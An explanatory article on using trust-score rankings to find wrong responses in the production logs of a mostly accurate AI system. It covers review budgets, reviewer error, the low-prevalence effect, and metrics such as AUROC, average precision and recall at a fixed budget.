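# Finding the likely wrong responses in the production logs of a mostly accurate AI system

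## Why does a system that is right 95 percent of the time still overwhelm its reviewers?

A deployed language-model system handles requests from real users, such as drafting replies to customers, summarising files, looking up policies or writing code. The organisation that runs the system usually keeps a log of what users asked and what the system answered. Many systems work in several steps, fetching documents or calling other software before they reply. The log of one request with all its steps is called a trace. *AI Evals*, a guide for practitioners, includes in the trace everything from the user's first query to the final response.

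Teams read these records to learn whether the system works, and most have not replaced that reading with automatic checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Pan and colleagues studied 86 deployed systems in 26 domains and found that 74 percent relied primarily on human evaluation.

The error rate is the share of all responses that are wrong. The review budget is the number of responses that people can read in a given period. Suppose a system answers 10,000 requests a day with an error rate of 5 percent, and its team has a review budget of 250 responses a day. The system produces 500 wrong responses a day, so the team could read only half of them even if someone had already removed all the correct ones. In practice the wrong responses are mixed in with the correct ones, so the team must choose which 250 to read.

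A team that can review 250 responses a day can draw them at random, or it can give each response a trust score, a number that is higher when the response is more likely to be right. Sorting the day's log by this score produces a ranking, and reviewers read from the lowest score up until the budget runs out. The score may come from the answering model's own uncertainty, a second model that assesses the response, fixed rules, or what the user did next. Even quite a poor score can be useful. If half of the 250 lowest-scoring responses are wrong, the team finds 125 errors, ten times as many as it would expect from a random sample at a 5 percent error rate.

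Two systems with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports on two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To bring both to 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of the cases for one system and 29.6 percent for the other.

### What the reading is for

A team that reads logs to find errors it can fix wants many varied wrong responses, because ten copies of the same error lead to one repair. It can read the logs a day or a week late without much loss. A ranking helps most with this kind of reading.

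To measure the error rate, the team needs a random sample of the whole log rather than a ranked queue. If half the responses in a ranked queue are wrong, the team still does not know whether the system fails 5 percent of the time or 15. A random sample of 250 responses is enough to estimate a 5 percent error rate to within about three percentage points, whether the system answers ten thousand requests a day or ten million.

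Timing is tighter when the team wants to stop a wrong answer before anyone relies on it, because the trust score has to exist before the response goes out and a reviewer has to be free to check it then. In AI Engineer's *Mission-Critical Evals at Scale* (2025), Christopher Lovejoy describes how Anterior, whose software helps insurers decide on medical treatment requests, can hold doubtful cases for a clinician in this way. Holding a right answer delays the user without improving the answer. If the team in the example held its 250 least trusted responses and half of them were wrong, 125 users would wait for a reviewer to confirm a right answer, and 375 wrong answers would still go out.

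### One error an hour

Of 250 responses drawn at random from the day's log, 12 or 13 are wrong on average, and the other 487 or so wrong responses go unread. Chance alone can move the number found between about 6 and 19 from one day to the next, so a rise from 9 errors on Monday to 16 on Tuesday is no reason for alarm. At three minutes a response, a reviewer reads 20 an hour and finds about one error. The full daily review takes twelve and a half hours. To find half of the day's errors this way, the team would have to read half of the log, which would take 250 hours.

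Three minutes is, if anything, a low estimate. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), online workers checked the factual accuracy of single sentences from Gemini's responses at a rate of about 25 an hour, or one every 2.4 minutes, and a whole response has many sentences. Lovejoy's staffing example is based on 100 reviews per clinician per day, or just under five minutes each in an eight-hour day. If each response takes ten minutes, which is quite possible for a trace with many steps, a reviewer of a system that is right 95 percent of the time encounters an error every three hours and twenty minutes on average.

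When a reviewer reads responses at random, the average time to find an error is the time per response divided by the error rate. Errors therefore take longer to find as the system improves. At three minutes per response, finding one takes an hour when the system is right 95 percent of the time and five hours when it is right 99 percent of the time. The improvement benefits users, but it slows down the engineers who are looking for errors to fix.

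Traffic growth also overwhelms reviewers, because if a company reviews a fixed share of decisions, the reading grows as fast as the traffic and the staff does not. Lovejoy gives the example of a company that handles 1,000 decisions a day and reviews half of them, which takes five clinicians. At 10,000 decisions a day, reviewing half takes fifty clinicians, more people than Anterior employed at the time. If the company cuts the share to 5 percent, it needs only five clinicians again, but it will need fifty once traffic reaches 100,000 decisions a day.

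A team can keep reading a fixed number of responses as volume grows, but it will miss a larger share of the errors. If the system in the running example grew to 100,000 responses a day and the team kept reading 250, it would still find 12 or 13 errors, now out of 5,000. Its estimate of the error rate would be just as good as before, but the chance that any particular wrong response is read would fall from one in 40 to one in 400.

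### Failure modes that never come up

Many of the 500 wrong responses share a cause. For example, the system quotes last year's refund terms, or drops a condition from a question that is several sentences long. A kind of error with a common cause is called a failure mode, and an engineer can repair it. Some failure modes are so common that anyone who reads the log for a morning will find them, but the rest may go unnoticed for months.

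If a failure mode occurs in a share p of all responses, n independent random reads all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a 95 percent chance, a reviewer needs n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) reads, or roughly 3/p when p is small. For a failure mode in 0.5 percent of responses, that is 598 reads.

| Share of responses with the failure mode | Cases per day in the example | Chance that one day's 250 random reads include a case | Random reads for a 95 percent chance of one sighting | Days of the whole review budget |
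|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 100 | 92 percent | 299 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 percent | 50 | 71 percent | 598 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 percent | 10 | 22 percent | 2,995 | 12 |
| 0.01 percent | 1 | 2.5 percent | 29,956 | 120 |

A failure mode in 0.1 percent of responses reaches ten users a day, or 3,650 a year, and the team needs twelve days of its entire reading budget to be fairly sure of seeing it once. One odd answer looks like an accident, and a reviewer may need to see three before recognizing the pattern. For the failure mode at 0.5 percent, a 95 percent chance of seeing three examples takes about 1,260 reads, which is five days of reading, compared with two and a half days for one example.

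Most teams read far less than the one in the example. *AI Evals* suggests reviewing at least 100 fresh traces every two to four weeks, and 10 to 20 a week in between. If a team drew its 100 traces at random, it would have a 39 percent chance of seeing a failure mode that affects one response in 200. The guide instead advises searching for rare failures through signals that go with them, such as retries or unusually long traces. It also advises keeping some random traces in every batch, because a classifier trained to flag likely failures favours the problems it can already detect.

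### When the reviewer is wrong

All of this assumes that reviewers correctly judge every response they open. Suppose instead that they misjudge 5 percent of right responses and 5 percent of wrong ones, an error rate most employers would accept.

A random sample of 250 responses contains 12.5 wrong ones on average, and the reviewers correctly flag 95 percent of them, or 11.9. They also mistakenly flag 5 percent of the 237.5 right responses, which is another 11.9. So half of the errors that the team hands to its engineers are actually right responses. The team also reports an error rate of 9.5 percent when the true rate is 5 percent, because it has flagged nearly 24 of the 250 responses.

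Now give the same people a queue in which half the entries are wrong. They read 125 wrong responses and flag 118.75, and they read 125 right ones and flag 6.25. Of the 125 flags, 5 percent are false. The reviewers are no better than they were. There are simply fewer right responses for them to be mistaken about. If e is the share of wrong responses in what they read, f the share of right responses they flag and m the share of wrong responses they miss, the share of false flags is

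(1 − e)f / [(1 − e)f + e(1 − m)].

When e is small, the false flags f dominate this expression, so wrongly flagging even a small fraction of the right responses makes many of the flags false. Engineers who look into twelve reported errors and find that six are not errors will soon stop looking, and the formula does not account for this.

A second person could read whatever the first one flags, but this helps less when both tend to make the same mistakes. It would add only 24 reads a day to the 250. If the second reader also erred 5 percent of the time, independently of the first, the false flags would drop from 11.9 to 0.6, and about 0.6 real errors would be lost. Independence is a strong assumption, though. In the DeepMind experiment, 475 people judged 1,918 sentences, and a single judgement matched the reference label 75.1 percent of the time. When Jain and colleagues took the majority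 of the five or six judgements on each sentence, accuracy rose to 80.6 percent. Five people who each erred independently at the individual rate would have reached about 90 percent. The gap suggests that certain sentences misled many readers at once, and a second reader helps least with those sentences.

The 75.1 percent accuracy also suggests that 5 percent is a low estimate of how often reviewers make mistakes. The participants were online workers not selected for skill in fact-checking, and the same pool reached 82.7 percent in a later round. But if a team's reviewers misjudged a quarter of both right and wrong responses, they would flag 9 real errors and 59 correct responses in a random sample of 250.

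Teams often check their reviewers by agreement, the share of cases on which two people give the same verdict. Lovejoy reports 95 percent agreement between human reviewers at Anterior, but gives no details of the sample or the calculation. When errors are rare, agreement can be high even if reviewers often flag different responses. If two reviewers each flag 5 percent of the log and agree on 95 percent of it, each has flagged 2.5 percent that the other passed, and both have flagged the same 2.5 percent. Each therefore confirms only half of the other's flags. If they had each flagged 5 percent at random, they would still have agreed on 90.5 percent of the log. A more useful measure is how often the second reviewer confirms a flag.

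### The low-prevalence effect

Reviewers may also miss more errors because the errors are rare. The evidence comes from laboratory studies of visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had observers search displays somewhat like baggage X-rays. Observers missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and his co-authors proposed that observers give up each search a little sooner after repeatedly being right that there was no target.

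*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) attributes many misses of rare targets to observers who saw the target but pressed "absent" out of habit. Twenty young adults looked for a tool among 3 to 18 everyday objects, over 1,400 displays, with a tool present in 50, 10 or 2 percent of them. The ten participants who could not change an answer missed 10, 19 and 31 percent of the tools at those three rates. The other ten, who could press a key to reverse their previous answer, missed 4, 10 and 10 percent. Average response times were under three seconds. The paper contrasts this with the 30 to 90 seconds radiologists spend on an X-ray, and cites a radiological study in which prevalence had no significant effect on accuracy.

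*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which trained radiologists and airport screeners missed more targets when targets were rare, and drivers noticed fewer road hazards. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to measure how rarity affects sensitivity and the criterion. Sensitivity is how well an observer can tell a target from a non-target, and the criterion is how much evidence the observer demands before reporting a target. Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity (0.13 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that includes zero), but it shifted the criterion by 1.80 standard deviations, making people more reluctant to report a target. The exact size of that shift is uncertain because smaller studies showed larger shifts, which may point to publication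 bias, and more than half of the eligible results lacked the data for inclusion. In most of the low-prevalence conditions, targets made up 2 to 5 percent of cases, a range that includes the 5 percent error rate of a system that is right 95 percent of the time.

Inattention may also explain why reviewers miss rare errors. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared searches at 10 and 50 percent target prevalence in 60 people and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering.

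People also tend to miss a particular kind of target more often when that kind is rare. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) reports a logarithmic relation between how often a target appeared and how often people found it. The data came from a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92 percent of the targets that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, and 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. If log reviewers also caught only 27 percent of the cases of a failure mode found in 0.1 percent of responses, the 2,995 reads in the table would become about 11,000.

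It is unclear whether log reviewers do that badly. Slips of the hand should hardly matter when a reviewer spends three minutes on a response, types a verdict and can go back to change it. Early quitting and wandering attention seem more likely to carry over to log review, because a reviewer reading responses at random sees an average of 19 acceptable ones for every bad one, and it is natural to start skimming.

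The shift in criterion could go either way. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when observers learned after every trial whether they had been right, which log reviewers seldom learn. They also describe experiments on sorting things into categories, in which people without feedback did the opposite and began to include doubtful cases in a category as it became rare. Deciding whether a response is "wrong" is at least as much like sorting as like looking for a knife in a suitcase. So a bored reviewer might pass real errors, or might start to flag awkward phrasing because nothing worse has turned up. The two habits distort the measured error rate in opposite directions. In the running example, reviewers who miss 30 percent of errors and raise no false alarms will report an error rate of 3.5 percent, while those who misjudge 5 percent of right and wrong responses alike will report 9.5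 percent.

Attempts to reduce the effect have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing people's responses and having two people search together. The only one that increased detection of rare targets was to break up the long stretches in which targets were rare with bursts of displays in which they were common and people received feedback. It also increased false alarms. A ranked queue similarly makes errors more common among the responses a reviewer sees, moving their share from 5 percent towards the 50 percent at which people search well in the laboratory. This is a reason to expect ranking to help reviewers detect errors as well as save them time, but the experiments used images, and the inference still needs to be tested on text.

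### People checking language-model output

People miss many errors in language-model output even when errors are common. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 people with at least basic Python, who each used a coding agent on six programming tasks. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code, in two it made a mistake that the automatic checks exposed, and in two it made a mistake that passed the checks. Participants had been told that the checks covered only basic functionality. They caught and fixed 28 of the 71 mistakes that passed the checks. In 34 of the 43 cases they failed to fix, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide than confidence to whether they had caught the mistake. They spent 10.8 minutes on average when they caught it and 5.8 when they did not. Reviewers who are given three minutes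 per response may therefore get through many responses but find few of the errors.

A result from the same experiment resembles the bursts of common targets. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The groups were tiny (twelve people and six) and the tasks differed in difficulty, but the difference remained when Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty.

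Doctors also seem to miss errors in AI output. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study in which Biro and colleagues showed 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-written draft replies, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), the physicians sent 35 to 45 percent of the erroneous drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal with the errors sufficiently. The error rate in the drafts was 22 percent, more than four times the rate in the running example.

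Experts who knew that their job was to check did somewhat better. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) falsified some of an AI system's ratings of teaching videos by at least two points on a five-point scale, then had 12 people with teaching experience review the ratings. The instructions warned that the assistant could be wrong but did not mention planted errors. In random pairs of one sound and one falsified rating, the experts agreed more with the sound one 77 percent of the time, counting ties as half. The researchers had kept only planted errors that a viewer could verify from the video, so the task was easier than reviewing most logs would be.

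None of these experiments was designed to vary how rare the errors were, so they cannot show how much worse the same people would do when only 5 percent of responses are wrong. But they do suggest that it is optimistic to assume a reviewer misjudges only one response in twenty.

A team that ranks responses by a trust score has to decide whether to show reviewers the score. Jain and colleagues tested a similar choice. They selected the 280 sentences their AI fact-checker was least confident about and showed different groups of people different parts of its output. Without help, people judged 69.3 percent of the sentences correctly. On the sentences the AI got wrong, people who saw its verdict and confidence did significantly worse than unaided readers. People who saw only the verdict also did worse on those sentences, but the difference was not statistically significant. Displays that added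 the AI's reasoning to its verdict influenced people most, both towards right answers when the AI was right and towards wrong answers when it was wrong.

The display that worked best showed only search results and quoted passages, with no verdict, reasoning or score. Raters' accuracy rose to 73.3 percent overall. It rose from 71.3 to 79.3 percent on sentences the AI had judged correctly, and did not fall on sentences the AI had misjudged. The benefit was gone in a later round, when the pool of raters had more practice. In that round, raters were less accurate with the fullest display, which included verdicts and confidence, than with no help.

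Two other experiments support this. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's two most likely answers did much better on questions the model had answered correctly, but not meaningfully better on those it had answered incorrectly. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared explanations written by a language model with passages retrieved from the source document. Both made checking faster, but the explanations led people to rely more on the generated answers and catch fewer incorrect ones. For more complex checks, people may be more accurate when they are sent to the whole document.

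The system should therefore use the trust score to sort responses but hide it from reviewers, at least until they have recorded a verdict. Even without the score, reviewers who know they are reading the day's most suspicious responses will expect errors, and some will mark correct responses as wrong. Mixing in randomly drawn responses, without labeling them, weakens that cue.

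## How can a team tell whether a ranking is good when errors are rare?

A ranking is worth using if its lowest-scoring responses contain many more errors than a random sample of the same size. To check this, a team needs responses that people have already labelled right or wrong, and a measure suited to the number of responses it can read. A ranking can score well on some popular measures even if the team would find few errors in the first 250 responses it reads. Other measures barely change between a useless ranking and a perfect one.

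### Errors inside and outside the budget

Let N be the number of responses, e the error rate and b the review budget as a share of all responses. In the running example, N is 10,000, e is 0.05 and b is 0.025. The log contains eN wrong responses, and the team reads bN responses, starting with those that have the lowest trust scores.

Error recall, R, is the share of all wrong responses that fall within the budget:

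R = (wrong responses read) / (all wrong responses).

Queue precision, P, is the share of the responses read that turn out to be wrong. The team reads R × eN wrong responses out of bN, so

P = eR / b.

The residual error rate is the share of wrong responses among those nobody read. After the reading, eN − R × eN = eN(1 − R) wrong responses are left, among N − bN = N(1 − b) unread ones. Dividing the first number by the second gives

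residual error rate = e(1 − R) / (1 − b).

If half of the 250 responses read are wrong, recall is 125/500 = 0.25 and the residual error rate is 375/9,750, or 3.8 percent. Gulati and Wunder (2026) prove the formula by the same count in *Auditing the Judge*. They also point out that when e and b are fixed, recall and residual error rate determine each other, so a vendor who quotes both provides no more evidence than one who quotes either.

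A team that reads fewer responses than there are errors can reach a recall of at most b/e, which is 0.5 in the example. The residual error rate varies only from 5.0 percent after random reading to 2.6 percent after reading with a perfect ranking, and ten extra points of recall lower it by only half a percentage point. Recall therefore shows the difference between two rankings more clearly. But recall counts every error once, whether or not anyone can repair it, which is why *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) proposes measures that take repair into account.

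Some papers set a target for residual error and report how much review is needed to reach it. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) does this for a model that sorts patients' treatments into successive lines of therapy. To bring residual error down to 5 percent, clinicians had to review 44.6 percent of patients with the paper's selection method, 62.2 percent if they started with the model's least confident cases, and 81.9 percent in random order. An oracle needed 29.8 percent. On average, random review does not change the error rate among unread cases, so the 81.9 percent figure suggests that the paper divides the remaining errors by the whole cohort. That quantity is e(1 − R), where e is the original error rate and R is the share of errors found, and it falls with every error a reviewer corrects. Residual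 errors from different papers are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

### What AUROC averages

The most widely published measure of a ranking is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right response gets a higher trust score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half:

AUROC = P(s_right > s_wrong) + ½ P(s_right = s_wrong).

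A score that carries no information has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. The running example has 9,500 × 500 = 4.75 million pairs of one right and one wrong response. An AUROC of 0.80 means that a fifth of those pairs are in the wrong order. The average wrong response then has 1,900 right responses ahead of it in the queue, but the team reviews only the first 250 responses.

Gulati and Wunder show how AUROC relates to error recall:

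average error recall over all budgets = e/2 + (1 − e) × AUROC.

This is because the average recall is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong response comes before a randomly chosen stopping point in the queue. With probability e, the response at the stopping point is also wrong, and either of the two is equally likely to come first, which contributes e/2. With probability 1 − e, the response at the stopping point is right, and the chance that the wrong one comes before it is the AUROC. A log of N responses adds 1/(2N), which is 0.00005 for 10,000 responses.

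The average covers every budget from zero to the whole log, so AUROC gives equal weight to an 80 percent budget and a 5 percent one. In the running example, an AUROC of 0.80 corresponds to an average recall of 0.785. The team's recall will be nowhere near that, because its budgets of up to 2.5 percent make up only a fortieth of the range.

Two rankings with the same AUROC can differ greatly in how many errors a team finds early, as an invented example shows. Ranking A puts 200 of the 500 wrong responses at the front of the queue and scatters the other 300 at random among the right ones. Ranking B puts 3,800 right responses at the end and scatters all 500 wrong ones at random among the other 5,700 right ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.70 and an average recall of 0.69. In 250 reads, the team would find about 202 errors with ranking A and about 20 with ranking B. Only after about 3,900 reads would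 the team have found more errors with ranking B. Ranking B would suit an organisation that reads most of its log and wants to know which responses it can safely skip.

Real scores with similar AUROCs can also catch different shares of the errors, though less dramatically. Gulati and Wunder compared a model's own verdict on its answers with a probe, a small classifier that predicts correctness from the model's internal activations. For Qwen2.5 7B on school maths problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.858 and the verdict's was 0.873, a difference that chance could explain. With a 5 percent review budget, the probe caught 40 percent of the errors and the verdict caught 31 percent.

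Chemists had the same problem when they began using computers to rank compounds for laboratory testing. *A desirability-based multi objective approach for the virtual screening discovery* gives the same relation between AUROC and average recall in different notation. *Implicit-descriptor ligand-based virtual screening by means of collaborative filtering* calls the problem early recognition, and warns that AUROC can favour the wrong model when only the compounds at the top of the list will be tested. Screening papers therefore often add an enrichment factor, the number of hits near the top of the list divided by the number expected from random picking. For a review queue, the enrichment factor is P/e.

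### How many errors 250 reads would find

AUROC alone does not determine how many errors a team will find, but with an assumption about the shape of the scores it gives a rough idea. Suppose the scores of wrong responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of right responses follow one with mean δ and the same standard deviation. The difference between a right and a wrong score then has mean δ and standard deviation √2, so

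AUROC = Φ(δ/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. An AUROC of 0.80 requires δ = 1.19. The team reads every response below a cutoff t, which satisfies

eΦ(t) + (1 − e)Φ(t − δ) = b,

and the error recall is Φ(t). With AUROC 0.80 the cutoff is −0.93. About 17.6 percent of the wrong responses and 1.7 percent of the right ones fall below it, which makes 88 wrong and 162 right.

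| Ranking | Errors found in 250 reads | Error recall | Queue precision | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order (AUROC 0.50) | about 12 | 0.025 | 5 percent | 5.0 percent |
| AUROC 0.70 | 49 | 0.10 | 20 percent | 4.6 percent |
| AUROC 0.80 | 88 | 0.18 | 35 percent | 4.2 percent |
| AUROC 0.90 | 153 | 0.31 | 61 percent | 3.6 percent |
| AUROC 0.95 | 202 | 0.40 | 81 percent | 3.1 percent |
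| Perfect order (AUROC 1) | 250 | 0.50 | 100 percent | 2.6 percent |

Without a ranking, a reviewer finds one error an hour. With a ranking, the reviewer finds one every eight and a half minutes if the AUROC is 0.80, and about every five minutes if it is 0.90. To find half of the day's errors, the team would need to read half of the log without a ranking, about 1,360 responses with an AUROC of 0.80, or about 580 with 0.90.

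The normal model is only an illustration, and its predictions can be too high or too low. For an AUROC of 0.70 it predicts 49 errors, but rankings A and B, which both have that AUROC, yield 202 and 20. Its predictions can also be wrong for real scores, such as those from the probe and the verdict that Gulati and Wunder tested on Gemma 3's answers to the same maths problems. At a 5 percent budget, the normal model would predict a recall of about 0.40 for the probe, which measured 0.49, and about 0.34 for the verdict, which measured 0.26.

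Benchmarks on which the model often fails can make a score look better than it will in production. AUROC does not depend on the error rate, so *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) recommends it for comparing models with different error rates. Queue precision, however, depends heavily on the error rate. Under the normal model, if half the responses in a log are wrong and the team reads the lowest-scoring 2.5 percent, a score with an AUROC of 0.90 gives a queue precision of 99 percent. If 5 percent are wrong, the same score and budget give 61 percent.

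### Average precision

Average precision gives more weight to the front of the queue. Go down the ranking, and each time a wrong response comes up, note the queue precision at that point. The average of these values over all W wrong responses is

AP = (1/W) × Σ P_k,

where P_k is the queue precision at the point where the k-th wrong response appears. If the first three responses are wrong, right and wrong, the first two values are 1 and 2/3. A random order has an average precision close to the error rate, so 0.05 in the example. Rankings A and B, which AUROC cannot tell apart, have average precisions of about 0.46 and 0.08.

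Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued that measures built on precision suit rare classes better because people misread specificity. Specificity here is the share of right responses that stay out of the queue. At an AUROC of 0.80 in the table, it is 98.3 percent, which sounds excellent even though 162 of the 250 queued responses are right.

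*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) disputes the idea that rarity is the reason to prefer average precision to AUROC. It proves that swapping two neighbouring responses that are in the wrong order always raises AUROC by the same amount, but raises average precision more when the pair is near the front of the queue. Whether that is desirable depends on how the ranking will be used. A team that reads 2.5 percent of its log has good reason to care most about the front, and would have the same reason if errors were common.

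McDermott and colleagues also simulated two groups, with the rare class making up 5 percent of one and 1 percent of the other. They repeatedly made small random changes to the ranking and kept whichever most improved average precision. The ranking improved for the 5 percent group and got worse for the 1 percent group. When they selected changes by AUROC instead, it improved for both. A team that tunes its trust score on average precision could likewise end up with a score that works well for the kinds of request that fail often and poorly for the rest, so it should also compute recall separately for each kind of request.

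Average precision has two further drawbacks for a review team. It counts errors ranked far below the point where reviewers stop reading, and it rises with the error rate, so it can change from month to month even when the ranking is equally good. Error recall at the team's actual budget avoids the first problem and is the right figure for choosing a ranking. Measuring recall at a few nearby budgets also shows whether the result depends on the exact cutoff. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) reports the share of errors caught at seven budgets between 1 and 20 percent.

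A score with few distinct values also needs a rule for breaking ties. Suppose a score from 1 to 5 gives the lowest mark to 100 responses, 60 of them wrong, and the next mark to 600 responses, 120 of them wrong. A team that can read 250 responses reads all of the first 100 and 150 of the 600. If it picks those 150 at random, it can expect to find 60 + 150 × 120/600 = 90 errors in total. If it sorts tied responses by time of arrival, the result depends partly on which requests happened to arrive first. Both *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* and Gulati and Wunder randomly break ties at the cutoff.

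### Accuracy among the trusted responses

Research on when a model should decline to answer often reports the model's accuracy on the answers that remain after it drops the doubtful ones. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) calls this rejection accuracy. It equals 1 minus the residual error rate, and it is of little use for judging a system that starts at 95 percent accuracy.

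For this system, accuracy among the top-scored 80 percent of responses differs by only five points between a useless score and a perfect one. Under the normal model, it is 95.0 percent for a useless score, 97.5 percent for an AUROC of 0.80, 98.8 percent for 0.90 and 100 percent for a perfect score. Rankings A and B give 96.9 and 95.8 percent, about a point apart, even though the team finds ten times as many errors in its 250 reads with ranking A. For a system that is right 60 percent of the time, the same measure is more informative because it ranges from 60 to 75 percent.

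Another common measure, the area under the risk-coverage curve, averages the residual error rate over all budgets. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that a few errors with very high trust scores can dominate this average. In one of the paper's image-recognition tests, a method that was worse at both classifying and ranking got the better score because of errors on ambiguous or mislabeled images.

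Traub and colleagues propose averaging e(1 − R) instead, the unread errors as a share of all responses. From the identity for average recall, this comes to

(1 − AUROC) × e(1 − e) + e²/2.

In the running example, an AUROC of 0.80 gives a value of 0.01075 on the new measure, or about 108 unread errors in 10,000 responses, averaged over all budgets. On five of six image datasets, the new measure changed which of 13 confidence scores ranked in the top three. Traub and colleagues intend it for researchers who develop methods without a particular use in mind. They treat evaluation at a fixed working point as a separate task, and a team with 250 reads a day has such a point.

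### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it can be read as a probability, so that 80 percent of the responses with a score of 0.8 are right. A ranking does not need calibrated scores, because it depends only on their order. Halving or squaring every score between 0 and 1 keeps the order the same, so the team reads the same 250 responses. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested models that estimate whether a security filter's verdict is correct, on 13 datasets held out from training. Even the best calibrated had an average gap of about 20 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, but their AUROC was still high. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) criticizes AUROC for ignoring calibration. That criticism is fair where a decision depends on the probability itself, but ignoring calibration does no harm when the team only reads the 250 responses with the lowest scores.

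Calibration matters when the scale of the scores changes for only part of the log. If responses to Spanish requests score lower than equally reliable responses to English ones, the queue will fill with Spanish requests. The team can check for this by comparing the average score and the error rate for each kind of request.

A fixed threshold, such as "hold every response that scores below 0.7", depends on the scores' values, not just their order. If a model update lowers all scores a little, the rule may hold 2,000 responses instead of 250. Teams that hold doubtful responses before users see them almost have to use a threshold, because they must decide on each response before the rest of the day's log exists. They need labelled data from their own traffic to set it.

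Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested how well thresholds work when they are chosen on a different kind of question. For each of 19 uncertainty scores, they chose thresholds on 500 labelled answers to reach given levels of recall, then compared those targets with the recall they got on 1,000 trivia questions. For Llama-3-8B, 17 of the 19 scores missed the target by less than 0.05 on average when the thresholds also came from trivia questions. When the thresholds came from maths problems, 15 missed by more than 0.10, and the worst missed by 0.295.

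Ranking responses and reading a fixed number each day avoids this problem, but the team can't tell from the length of the queue that errors have increased. It reads 250 responses however well the system did that day. New kinds of request can also make the ranking itself worse, and no choice of cutoff can fix that.

### How many labelled errors a fair test needs

To measure recall, the team has to know about the errors that the ranking missed, so labels from the ranked queue alone are not enough. The simplest way to find those errors is to label a random sample. At a 5 percent error rate, a sample of 1,000 responses contains about 50 errors, and the team estimates recall as the share of those 50 that the ranking caught. The 950 correct responses add little to the precision of that estimate.

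Suppose the team tests a score at a 5 percent budget, and the 50 lowest-scoring responses of the 1,000 include 23 of the 50 errors. Recall is 0.46. The usual 95 percent interval for a share R measured on W errors is

R ± 1.96 × √(R(1 − R)/W),

which gives 0.46 ± 0.14. The true recall could be 0.33 or 0.59. Gulati and Wunder prefer the Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small counts and here runs from 0.33 to 0.60.

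| Labelled errors | Labelled responses at a 5 percent error rate | Interval around a recall of 0.46 | Reading time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | ± 0.14 | 50 hours |
| 100 | 2,000 | ± 0.10 | 100 hours |
| 200 | 4,000 | ± 0.07 | 200 hours |
| 400 | 8,000 | ± 0.05 | 400 hours |

The first row takes the team in the example four days of its whole review budget, and the last row takes 32. Halving the interval always takes four times as many labels. If the system improves to 99 percent accuracy, every row needs five times as many responses.

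Medical statisticians have studied the same problem for models that predict illness or death. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) tested six published models on repeated samples from a large dataset and concluded that a validation needs at least 100 events, meaning cases of the predicted outcome, and ideally 200 or more. If the events are wrong responses and the error rate is 5 percent, a team would need to label at least 2,000 responses, and ideally 4,000 or more. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites a suggestion that detecting small differences takes more than 250 events. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* warns that many published validations are too small, which can lead to misleading claims that one model beats another.

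In *Does the Ranking Hold?*, Mittal and Mittal (2026) tested four ways of detecting false answers on 200 trivia questions. The two small models they used answered only 12 and 5 of the questions correctly, so the rare class was right answers rather than errors. The intervals for AUROC were between 0.13 and 0.36 wide and could not separate the best method from the others on either model. The paper nevertheless concludes that the order of the four methods inverts between the two models, with a rank correlation of −0.80. Two random orderings of four items have a correlation that low or lower one time in six.

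A team comparing two scores can learn more from its labels by testing both on the same responses. In a paired bootstrap, the team draws responses from the labelled set with replacement, measures each score's recall on that draw, records the difference, and repeats this a few thousand times. Responses that are hard for both scores mostly cancel out in the difference. In the Qwen2.5 comparison, Gulati and Wunder had 107 errors, which was enough to establish that the probe was ahead at a 5 percent budget, but its lead could have been anywhere from about 2 to 18 points of recall.

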